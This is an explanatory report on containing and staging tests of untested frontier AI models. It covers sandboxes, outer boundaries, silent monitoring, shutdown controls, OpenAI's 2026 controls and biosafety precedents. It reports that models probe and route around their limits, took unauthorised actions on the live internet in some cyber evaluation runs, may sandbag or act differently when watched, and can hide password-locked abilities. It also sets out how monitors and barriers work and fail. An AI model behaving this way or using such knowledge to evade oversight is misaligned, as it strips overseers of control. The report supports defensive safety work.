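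The Office of Health and Safety's *Agent Summary Statements*, from an older edition of the US laboratory biosafety manual, recommends handling certain close relatives of Biosafety Level 4 viruses at Level 4, the highest level of laboratory containment, until laboratory experience shows whether they belong there. A developer could apply the same rule to a new model if the previous one in its family came close to a threshold.

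Planetary scientists go further and would contain samples from Mars, where nobody has found life. In 1997 a committee of the US National Academies recommended that Martian samples be "contained and treated as though potentially hazardous until proven otherwise". McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), in *Mars sample return campaign*, propose a way to decide when the samples have been shown not to be hazardous. They consider the risk low, because the surface of Mars is dry, cold and exposed to radiation, but they would still keep unsterilised samples in high containment until the combined evidence for the absence of a hazard reached a statistical threshold. They would start from prior knowledge and update the probability of a hazard after each analysis, much as the developer in the example does after a test.

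These precedents support strict containment at the start, but they also include a way to end it. A Mars mission would bring back a limited number of small samples, so scientists could study each one slowly. But a developer that strictly contained every checkpoint without saying what evidence would end the containment could keep its whole research programme at the maximum containment level indefinitely.

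The other main argument is that nobody knows the probabilities. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it down into smaller failures and estimating each one, as the US Reactor Safety Study did on a large scale in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that this method depends on identifying the possible failures in advance, which is much harder for a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment. Researchers on catastrophic AI risk disagree about the probabilities and even about which scenarios to consider. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that some risks, including loss of control, have no relevant historical record, and that numerical scores can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

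In the worked example, a developer might honestly put the probability of critical capability anywhere between 0.1% and 5%. Standard containment is best at the bottom of that range and the strictest level is best at the top, so the calculation gives little guidance. With a rule of starting at the maximum, the developer at least knows what to do while it gathers evidence. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* has a similar default for businesses. If a company's policy requires an expected-loss check and the evidence for it is missing, the company has to extend the pilot rather than treat the missing evidence as a pass.

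Precaution still requires weighing the downsides of preventive measures against the risk, because the measures must be proportionate. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) draws on a 2000 European Commission document to set out when the precautionary principle applies. There must be scientific uncertainty about a serious or irreversible harm, and doing nothing must be riskier than taking proportionate preventive measures.

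The principle may also depend on probabilities. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) examines a version that requires precautions for an AI system only if the probability that it is sentient is high enough. People who can't estimate that probability therefore can't be confident that the principle applies. A developer faces the same difficulty if it reserves the strictest containment for models with a "significant" chance of being dangerous.

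Applying the rule to every model would avoid this difficulty, but it would also cover small models that nobody has reason to fear. A reasonable compromise is to apply it above a set amount of training compute. Koessler and colleagues consider compute a very imperfect guide to risk, but they recommend it as an initial filter for precautionary measures because developers can measure and forecast it early. A developer can use this filter before the first run, but should set the threshold low enough to allow for better training methods.

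### The case against

The obvious objection to starting at the strictest level is cost. In the example, the developer would pay 20 units to contain each model at that level, although 99 in 100 are not critical. *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the US laboratory biosafety manual BMBL, warns that safeguards more rigorous than necessary can add expense and burden "with little safety enhancement". Using the strictest level only during a short test largely answers this objection, because the developer pays for a week or two of containment instead of three months. This does not help much if the developer has to repeat the test for every checkpoint.

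Strict containment also delays safety work. Researchers who study a model's flaws need access to it, often with the same tools that containment restricts. If they have to wait, they may take longer to discover how the model misbehaves and which safeguards work. The developer should count this delay as a drawback of strict containment, and for some projects it could be the largest one. The developer can reduce the delay by giving safety researchers access before product teams and by building secure facilities where they can do most of their work. Delay is a weaker reason for looser containment if the developer has not tried these measures.

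The most troubling objection is that people may evade a burdensome rule. BMBL warns that laboratory staff may get around required safeguards that are unnecessarily burdensome. At an AI company, an engineer with a deadline might copy a model to a less restricted machine, or a manager might approve so many exceptions that the rule hardly applies.

Suppose staff in the example bypass the strictest controls for some of their work and run the model under standard containment instead. By a rough estimate, once they do this for about 18% of their work, the expected harm is as high as under strict containment that everyone follows. The strictest controls would then cost the developer four times as much for no extra protection. The harm could be greater in practice, because staff might be most tempted to bypass the controls for the most capable models, which are the most useful.

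A developer can make evasion harder by enforcing the limits technically, so that no employee can remove them alone. It can also make evasion less tempting by publishing in advance how long the strictest containment will last, which tests must be finished and who can approve a lower level. If the results are unclear when that period ends, the strictest level should stay in place while the testers run another test that could settle the question. BMBL gives similar advice despite its warning about excessive safeguards. It says that when there is too little information to determine the risk, it is prudent to consider additional safeguards until more data are available.

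## What strict containment consists of and what it costs

In the worked example, the strictest level of containment was a single option with a cost of 20 units. In practice it is a set of separate limits, and a developer can have most of them in place while missing one that matters. The developer should have all of the following in place before an untested model's first run.

| Measure | Reason |
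|---|---|
| An outer boundary around the test environment | Real systems stay protected if the test environment fails |
| No live internet | The model can't reach outsiders' systems |
| Only the tools and credentials the test needs | The model could misuse any spare access |
| Few people with access | Fewer employees can misuse the model or loosen a limit by mistake |
| Encrypted weights | A thief who copies the files can't use them without the key |
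| Monitoring from the first run | Nobody knows yet how the model behaves |
| Independent checks on each limit | A limit may not work as its designers intended |
| A shutdown that reaches delegated work | Programs that the model started may keep running after it stops |

### The outer boundary

Most of these measures appear in an architecture that Lu proposes for evaluating AI agents. Its centre is a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that holds the agents under test, their tools and data, and any agents that help run the evaluation. A second boundary, enforced by separate means, surrounds the sandbox. The monitor, the test records and the controls that block actions sit between the two boundaries, where no agent should be able to alter them.

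The second boundary allows tests that would otherwise be reckless. Some evaluations test whether an agent can leave its sandbox, so the agent needs a real chance of succeeding. Lu suggests placing an imitation of an outside system just beyond the sandbox so testers can watch what the agent does when it gets there. The run can continue while the agent's actions remain visible and within agreed limits. Testers must stop the run if the agent threatens the outer boundary, reaches a test limit or does anything they can no longer monitor adequately.

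In production, an agent can reach real customers and data, so controls at several layers block unsafe actions before they cause harm. In a test, blocking the first unsafe step would hide what the agent would have done next, so testers may let a failure continue inside the outer boundary. For the riskiest runs, Lu recommends keeping fuller records and flagging unusual behaviour sooner than in production.

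Lu also explains how fairly simple controls can help contain a model that is better at hacking than its testers. Checking a specific condition can be much easier than solving the model's task. A network control, for instance, can block every connection to the public internet, whatever the connection is for. But engineers have to be able to state the condition exactly, and Lu accepts that this isn't possible for every safety property. A rule that recognises harmful code, for example, is much harder to write.

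For such judgements, the design adds supervisors, who may be people or AI systems. They assess a proposed action separately before comparing their findings, since one supervisor could miss a problem outside its expertise. This is slow and expensive, so testers should decide in advance which actions need more than one opinion. Lu proposes the architecture but reports no trial of how well its parts work together.

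### Access to tools and weights

A credential is a password or digital key that opens a system. Credentials left over from earlier work can give a model access that nobody meant it to have. The developer can avoid this by creating new credentials for each run, limiting them to what the task needs and having them expire when the run ends.

The list of people with access should also be short, because early tests often use a version of the model that has reduced safeguards and will help with almost anything. Requiring a second person's approval to remove a limit protects against carelessness as well as deliberate evasion, since an engineer can open a network connection for convenience and forget to close it.

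RAND, an American research organisation, described model weights as the core of a model's intelligence and capabilities in a 2024 study on protecting them. Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit between machines. But a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, so the developer also has to restrict which machines can do this and who controls the keys. Keeping the weights off the computer that the model operates, as Anthropic did in one of its tests, adds another barrier.

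### Monitoring, checking and stopping

A capable model may notice that testers are monitoring it and behave differently. Lu therefore recommends silent monitoring, in which records of the model's actions leave the sandbox through a one-way channel. The findings go to human evaluators and authorised controls, but not to the model.

Someone also has to check that the limits work. In Lu's example, a control is supposed to block connections from the sandbox to the internet. An independent verifier tries to confirm this by examining a separately collected record of network traffic during a test connection. Neither the agents nor the control can alter that record. The verifier checks again if staff change the environment in a way that could affect the control. A developer should do the first check before the model's first run, to find any misconfigured limit before the model can exploit it.

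Shutting down an agent may not stop all its work, because it may have passed tasks to other agents, scheduled tasks for later or started programs that run independently. Lu's design keeps a protected record of all this work and the permissions it uses. The shutdown controller uses the record to cancel tasks, disable schedules and withdraw access. Some tasks may start when the agent stops, so the controller has to disable those first.

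### OpenAI's controls after August 2026

OpenAI began rebuilding its research environment after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. In August it also had to decide how to contain Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold. Without waiting for confirmation, it introduced isolated test environments, restricted tools and networks, and stronger encryption of the weights. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

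OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that workloads that run model-written code need stronger sandboxes, as does any software that a model's output could compromise. The company designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also reduced standing privileges, meaning access that stays available when nobody is using it.

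The monitoring system checks every token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. Small detectors read the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to systems that use more compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists these as a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. Most activity never gets past the small detectors, so OpenAI can check every token without running its most compute-intensive monitors on everything.

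OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been violated, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at top priority. They then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. This is a sensible default because staff don't have to prove that the activity is dangerous before stopping it, but the two limits together could let the activity continue for about an hour.

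In October, OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The company tested the new boundaries by having its strongest models simulate attacks on them. Such attacks can show that a rule is inadequate, whereas Lu's verification checks that a control enforces its stated rule.

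OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives a detailed account.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff's ordinary work, outside isolation | Alignment training, misuse classifiers and monitoring |
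| External deployment | Products for people and organisations | Alignment training, misuse classifiers and later investigation |

During research, OpenAI relies on isolation because it does not think alignment training alone can yet prevent harm. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically calls the security team and stops the work. A model needs to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

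Staff can also stop research workloads through a central system. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system fails. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher writing a working stop function. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. 日本時事新聞 reports that in one September case, a person began reviewing an alert within three minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work.

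Under this scheme, a model that moves from research to internal deployment gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which gives it many more ways to do damage. Before this happens, OpenAI requires tests of the model's alignment and of how easy it is to monitor. The strictest containment covers only the research stage, so a mistake in the review that ends that stage could have very serious consequences.

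### What isolation takes away from a test

Models need practice at finding information, using websites and operating software. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026), removing all such tasks would disconnect training from the work models do later. OpenAI's partial solution was to collect and index a large number of web pages in advance, so that models can search and browse the saved copies without connecting to the internet.

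Saved pages work well for tasks that involve reading, but less well if a model has to create an account, negotiate with a seller or respond to a page that changes. Someone also has to choose which pages to save, so a model may fail because the manual it needed was missing. Testers can reduce this problem by first running the task with an existing model and adding any useful pages it looked for and couldn't find.

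Simulated services can replace some of the missing interaction. Testers can build an imitation shop, email system or company network and let the model act on it freely. But a real company's network has staff who make mistakes, defenders who respond to attacks and old, forgotten software. An imitation may be easier or harder to attack, so it can bias a score in either direction. A model may also recognise the imitation and act differently.

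A developer can estimate how much isolation affects scores by testing an older, well-understood model with and without live internet access. Suppose the older model passes 30% of a set of cyber tasks with live access and 22% with saved pages, a difference of about 0.42 in log-odds. If the new model passes 33% in isolation, adding 0.42 to its log-odds gives an estimate of about 43% with live access. This correction would move the model above the 40% threshold in the forecasting example.

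These numbers are invented, and the correction assumes that both models benefit equally from the internet. A stronger model may benefit more because it makes better use of what it finds. The developer can therefore treat the corrected score as a reason for caution, but not as a substitute for a realistic test. The tasks must also be harmless enough to run with the older model on the live internet, which rules out some of the most important ones.

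### Computing costs and delays

OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference, which is running a model to produce output, adds roughly 20% to the compute that inference uses, though the figure varies considerably between workloads. If a monitored job uses 1,000 chip-hours, monitoring adds about 200, or one sixth of the combined total. The estimate doesn't apply to unmonitored work or to the computation that updates a model's weights, so eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates the share when it compares the added compute to dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to monitoring. OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the cost directly to customers.

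Delay may have been more expensive. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the environment and expanded monitoring. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other workloads were waiting to move to the new environment. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar total.

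OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environment first, but even that research had to wait until the environment was ready. A developer can avoid much of this delay by building the environment in advance. OpenAI redesigned its controls while expensive training runs stood idle, so the same controls would probably cost a better-prepared company less.

A developer can reuse the same isolated network and saved web pages for several models, but it has to pay for monitoring on every run. In the expected-loss calculation, the cost of the strictest level should therefore fall after the first model. Lu would spread the cost further by having organisations share test environments and evidence about how well the controls work. Each team would then mainly check what differed in its own evaluation.

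Paperwork is a smaller burden. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's distant goal is for this documentation to become a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Writing down which controls protect a run could at least reveal a missing one before the run continues.

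### How biologists relaxed their rules

Biologists faced a similar decision in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Nobody knew whether a harmless laboratory bacterium would become dangerous after receiving genes from a virus or an animal. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to voluntarily postpone some of these experiments.

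About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work should resume under containment matched to the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk and judged some too dangerous to attempt with the containment then available. Their published statement recommended starting with stricter protection and adjusting it as methods improved and scientists learned more about the risks.

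The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary microbiology laboratory, to P4, which required airlocks, protective cabinets and treated exhaust air. They also set three levels of biological containment for the usual host, a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. The middle level required that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria be able to maintain the added DNA outside laboratory conditions.

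Scientists could use weaker physical containment if they used stronger biological containment, and vice versa. Experiments with random fragments of primate DNA, for example, required either a P4 laboratory with the middle level of biological containment or a P3 laboratory with the highest. For biological containment, the geneticist Roy Curtiss and his colleagues took about a year to develop a suitably disabled strain, which other researchers found difficult to grow. The safeguard made the experiment harder to do well, as isolation does in an AI test.

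Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen through these experiments. NIH researchers led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe tested one of the feared cases under maximum containment. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from the start of 1979, and by 1980 it allowed most K-12 experiments at the lowest level of physical containment.

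The rules became looser because scientists designed experiments to test whether they could safely be loosened. Several years of work without an accident also helped, but would have been weaker evidence alone. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the mouse experiment is a serious test for dangerous capabilities, run under the strictest containment.

Laboratories still use provisional rules for unfamiliar pathogens. When the new coronavirus appeared in early 2020, interim guidance from the World Health Organization allowed diagnostic work such as genetic sequencing at Biosafety Level 2, but called for Level 3 if laboratories grew the virus. The required containment depended on what laboratories did with the virus. An AI developer could similarly let a new model answer multiple-choice questions under lighter controls than it would need when attacking a practice network.

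### Where the comparison with microbes fails

An AI agent can try one way after another to get around its containment. A microbe can leak through a damaged filter or infect someone through a torn glove, and it can evolve, but it can't look for the damage or study the building to choose a better route. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models often kept looking for ways around its limits, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

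Using several barriers is less reassuring with an AI model than in a laboratory, because a model skilled enough to get past the first barrier is more likely than average to get past the second. Suppose each of two barriers has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If a model that gets past the first barrier has a one-in-five chance of getting past the second, the combined risk is one in 5,000, or 200 times as high. A developer can reduce this problem by using barriers that work in different ways, so that the same skill is less likely to defeat both.

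A good safety record is also less informative for AI models than it was for K-12. K-12 remained much the same organism from year to year, so biologists could reasonably apply old results to new experiments. A stronger model may get past a barrier that held against every earlier one, so the evidence that justified looser containment for one model does not automatically apply to its successor.

AI has no good equivalent of a disabled bacterium. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests comes closest, but testers often have to remove the refusals to measure what the model can do. OpenAI relies on isolation during research for much the same reason. Biologists could make the organism safer as well as the laboratory, but an AI developer has to depend mainly on the surrounding controls during the first test.

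A model is easier to contain than bacteria in one respect. Bacteria that survive outside a laboratory can multiply without further help, but a model needs suitable computers and a copy of its weights. A developer that controls both can stop the model completely, provided it also stops any work the model has started elsewhere. The developer loses this advantage if someone steals the weights.

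## Running the tests from least to most dangerous

Once strict containment is ready, the developer can begin with tests in which the model can do little except answer questions. Later tests give it more tools, more time or fewer safeguards, and the developer uses each result to prepare for the next test. The table shows one sequence.

| Stage | What testers do | Result that permits the next step | Result that stops the work |
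|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask knowledge questions, with no tools | Scores are close to the forecast | Scores are far above or below the forecast |
| 2 | Set automated tasks offline, with simple tools | Scores leave room for the gain expected from better tools | The model passes nearly every task or acts outside the task |
| 3 | Add better tools, more attempts and longer runs | Testers know of no easy way to raise the score much further | The model probes its limits, or monitoring can't keep up |
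| 4 | Use a reduced-safeguard or specially fine-tuned model | The score is below the capability threshold, or the stronger safeguards are ready | The model crosses the threshold before they are ready |
| 5 | Bring in experts and realistic simulated targets | Containment holds and the experts can explain the results | The model completes a serious simulated attack |
| 6 | Give outside testers access | Their findings agree with the developer's | They get much more out of the model than the developer did |

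Stopping means pausing until the developer has strengthened containment or built a better test. METR (2024) recommends a similar pause in an example protocol for testing autonomous models. It also warns that a developer under commercial pressure might design the replacement test to give the result it wants, so independent experts should examine the new test.

### Where the sequence comes from

Much of this is established practice. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses three tiers of testing, described in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It starts with automated tests that take a few days. If they suggest a worrying increase in ability, it spends one or two weeks on tests with tailored elicitation and some expert work. A large jump or a concerning finding leads to several weeks of intensive expert testing.

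*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes a similar progression. Developers first compare the new model with one they have already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test whether the model can remove a "bottleneck", a specific obstacle that keeps people from causing serious harm. They may then simulate most steps of an attack, from beginning to end.

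UK AISI calls its tiers a work in progress, and the Forum says developers often run different kinds of tests in parallel. Both organisations order their tests mainly by cost and depth. The six-stage sequence instead orders them by danger and adds a containment check before each stage, which neither organisation prescribes.

A cheap test can be more dangerous than an expensive one. A study in which volunteers use a model for harmless laboratory work is slow and expensive, but it gives the model few ways to act by itself. An automated cyber test with open internet access is much cheaper but more dangerous. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026, after the institute had been too slow to revisit a judgment about internet access made for earlier models.

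Developers seldom publish their own gates. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. None gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely which results would have disproved its conclusions.

### Setting containment for the next stage

Elicitation increases the ability that the developer is trying to contain. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

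In the invented cyber example from the forecasting section, the threshold was 40% of tasks, and each tenfold increase in compute added 0.95 to the log-odds. A gain equivalent to 5 to 20 times the compute would add 0.66 to 1.24. A model that passes 20% of the tasks with simple tools might then pass 33% to 46% with better ones. A developer that chose containment based on the 20% result would be preparing for a model well below the threshold, even though the model might exceed it when run with the better tools.

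The developer should instead set containment for the score it expects at the next stage, plus a generous margin for error. As with internet access, it can estimate how much the score will rise by testing an older model at both stages, though the new model's score may rise more.

Some elicitation also removes a barrier, such as the model's refusals. UK AISI notes that evaluators might produce a system riskier than the one they received, which they then have to protect accordingly. For example, a thief might want the weights of a copy fine-tuned for hacking more than those of the original. Before training such a copy, the developer should decide who may use it, where to keep its weights and when to delete them.

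### Questions and simple offline tasks

*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes the usual quick first test, which is to give the model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. The model has no tools in this test, so it can't act on what it knows. The main new danger is hazardous information in the answers, so the developer should restrict who can read them.

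UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* calls automated assessments "broad but shallow", and the institute uses them to show experts where to look more closely. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the institute's biology questions, and frontier models now score far higher. But UK AISI says a model needs far more than knowledge to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

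A surprisingly high score should stop the work because the developer planned containment for a weaker model. A surprisingly low score should also stop the work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a low score may come from a faulty test or from sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms.

The offline tasks show whether the model can act on what it knows. In a common cyber format called "capture the flag", the model has to find a piece of data hidden in a practice system. The offline tasks may be the first time testers let the model run code, so a mistake in the test environment could now matter.

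Testers should give partial credit for these tasks, since a model that completes four of an attack's five steps may need only one better tool to finish. UK AISI recommends splitting hard tasks into milestones so that testers can see how close a model is to a threshold.

### Better tools and longer runs

Some failures are poor evidence of what a model can do. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) give the examples of software that cuts off the instructions and a model that submits an unchecked answer with plenty of its budget left. Testers should fix such "spurious" failures, even during the final test, or count the run as a success. Refusals count as spurious because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them.

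METR treats a failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, as "real" if it has no obvious fix. Testers should still try to correct real failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but they don't correct any that remain in the final test. Some failures fall between real and easily fixed because the fix would help with one task and hurt with another. For example, a model that checks every step may avoid mistakes on a short task but run out of budget on a long one.

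At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. This is a useful checkpoint because another team can challenge the claim by trying to find one. METR called the guidelines informed guesses because it had based them on experience and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

METR's protocol also shows how a developer can turn task results into a decision. It sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 tasks take 1 to 4 minutes, and each level after that covers tasks four times as long. Testers average the model's success rates within each level and add up the averages to get L. The model's time horizon in hours is

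H = 4ᴸ / 60

Suppose a model passes every task at level 0, then 90%, 60% and 30% at the next three levels and none at higher levels. L is 2.8, and the horizon is about 49 minutes. Better tools might raise those three rates to 95%, 75% and 45%, and let the model pass 10% of the day-long tasks at level 4. L would then be 3.25 and the horizon about an hour and a half.

The developer raises the score to account for possible gains from further elicitation or training, then compares it with separate limits for keeping the weights, using the model internally, releasing it or building a stronger version. In 2024 METR suggested, as a very conservative bound, that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose substantial catastrophic risk through any of these actions. Better tools alone would raise the hypothetical model's horizon above one hour.

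Giving a model more attempts can matter as much as giving it better tools. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Rare unauthorised actions also become more likely over many long runs. This is the main new danger of this stage, so monitoring has to cover every run from beginning to end, including failed ones.

### Removing the safeguards

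Safeguards can hide much of what a model can do, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show. When Fable 5's filters detect cyber work, they pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so testing Fable 5 on cyber tasks largely measures Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the two performed about equally well on these tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far higher than both at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

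Testing models with reduced safeguards is common. UK AISI asks developers for a "helpful-only" version, and the Frontier Model Forum describes "low-refusal" models that developers keep only for assessments. The Forum reasons that attackers with few resources can already get around refusals, so a test with refusals in place would understate what those attackers could do.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts miss. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained models to hide certain abilities unless given a password, then tried to draw out the abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best. The cases were artificial, but they suggest that a developer should at least try fine-tuning before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

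Insider misuse and theft become more serious at this stage, so the developer should limit access to a few named testers, log all their queries and give each tester only the test set they need.

If this version crosses a capability threshold, the developer should stop until the stronger safeguards are in place. The public version's refusals don't protect the copy the testers are using, so they don't justify continuing.

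### Experts and realistic targets

Automated tasks measure skills separately, and a model that has the skills may still be unable to combine them. To test whether it can, UK AISI's experts may take the model through the steps of a planned scenario, such as a particular crime, or give it a broad goal and see how far it gets. For cyber tests, the target may be an imitation of a company's network. In biology, testers usually study "uplift", or how much the model improves people's results, by comparing people who have its help with people who have only the internet.

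Testers use harmless stand-ins for the most dangerous steps, so even a realistic study measures the risk indirectly. The Forum points out that such studies can also make the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because the organisers supply the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal. But a negative result may come from poor design or too few participants. The studies take so many resources that the Forum suggests running some periodically rather than for every model.

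A realistic target gives the model more to explore, and expert testers will push it harder than a script would. The developer should check the outer boundary again before this stage, since the model may now look beyond the imitation network. If the model completes a serious attack on that network, the testers have enough evidence for the containment decision. They shouldn't give it a harder target until the developer has reviewed the boundary.

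### How much access outside testers need

Outside testers choose their own methods, so they may find what the developer missed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes this as a test of whether the developer's safety claims are robust. But testers can only use methods their access allows, and broader access can expose the developer's secrets.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the main choices. With black-box access, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. The developer keeps the weights on its own machines, so the risk of theft is low. Testers can find obvious dangers, but they can't try enough questions to be confident nothing remains hidden.

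Grey-box access lets testers see some of the model's internal workings, including the probabilities behind each answer, and fine-tune the model on their own data. The probabilities give more precise estimates from fewer samples, and fine-tuning gives testers a better idea of the upper limit of what the model can do. However, someone could use the probabilities to work out parts of the model's design.

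With white-box access, testers can examine and change the model's internal activity and control how further training adjusts its weights. This allows the most accurate tests, including some that can uncover abilities no question would reveal. It also carries the greatest risk of theft, since a tester might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. The developer can reduce that risk by having testers work on its premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers, instead of giving them a copy. As of January 2026, outside testers had not tried full white-box access on any closed model.

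The risk of misuse doesn't follow the same order. Someone with black-box access to a reduced-safeguard model can't easily steal it, but could use it to plan an attack. The developer therefore has to vet testers and monitor their use even when they have only black-box access.

Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large jumps in capability, and white-box access for the biggest jumps or when a release decision depends on the results. They think companies could already provide grey-box access safely.

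Lack of time can limit testers as much as lack of access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers mostly have to use existing methods and have little chance to fix and rerun a failed test.

A longer collaboration can produce much more. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes several months of work on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models and unreleased safeguards, and turned off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. The project tested the safeguards, not the model's biological ability, but the same kinds of access would help test both.

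### Mythos Preview by stage

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes tests that fit most of these stages, although Anthropic did not publish them as a series of gates. Wider internal use began on 24 February, after the 24-hour review.

Knowledge questions alone would have given little warning. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article, reports that the model scored 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%. The model scored 57.4% on a test of practical virology questions, a score that *Section 2* of an online guide to the card describes as level with earlier models or slightly better.

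The change was much larger on the cybersecurity tasks. The guide's *Overview* reports a perfect score on Cybench, the set of tasks that forecasters had used in 2025. Under the staged scheme, this result would stop the work, because a perfect score shows only that the model's ability exceeds what the test can measure.

A harder test asked the model to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. According to *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model*, a blog post about the card, Mythos Preview succeeded fully in 72.4% of attempts and at least partially in 84%. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. A developer that chose containment for this test based on the older model's record would have been badly unprepared.

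Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview for some of its tests of chemical, biological and autonomous abilities. In one trial, people wrote plans for a virology procedure. Those with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. People with only the internet made 11.6, according to the wiki article *Claude Mythos Preview*. Experts found that the model over-engineered its plans and had trouble telling feasible ones from infeasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold, for novel weapons.

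Government bodies and other outside groups then contributed tests in areas including cyber, weapons and loss of control. Anthropic restricted the release to selected partners mainly because of the cyber results, although its safety policy did not require the restriction. Judged on the biology results alone, the model would have looked like a modest advance on Opus 4.6, so the developer needs to apply the gates to each kind of danger separately.

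### False comfort and lost time

The virology and science scores show how an early test can mislead. A developer might see an ordinary result and prepare too little for the next test. UK AISI considers it an open question how far its quick tests can replace the more intensive ones, and where they produce false negatives.

The sequence is safer if early results can raise containment but never lower it. After a low score on knowledge questions, testers would move on to the offline tasks with the containment already planned. The developer should sometimes put a model through every stage even when the early results look unremarkable. If the later stages keep revealing abilities that the early ones missed, the developer needs to replace the early tests.

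Developers can reasonably skip later stages for a clearly weak model. The Forum says developers typically exempt models they expect to remain well below the frontier on broad tests. For a model near the frontier, it recommends erring toward further assessment, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

Staging the tests would take 11 weeks if automated tests took one week, tailored elicitation two, expert work four and outside testing another four. METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The delay may matter more than the money to a company whose competitors are about to release a similar model.

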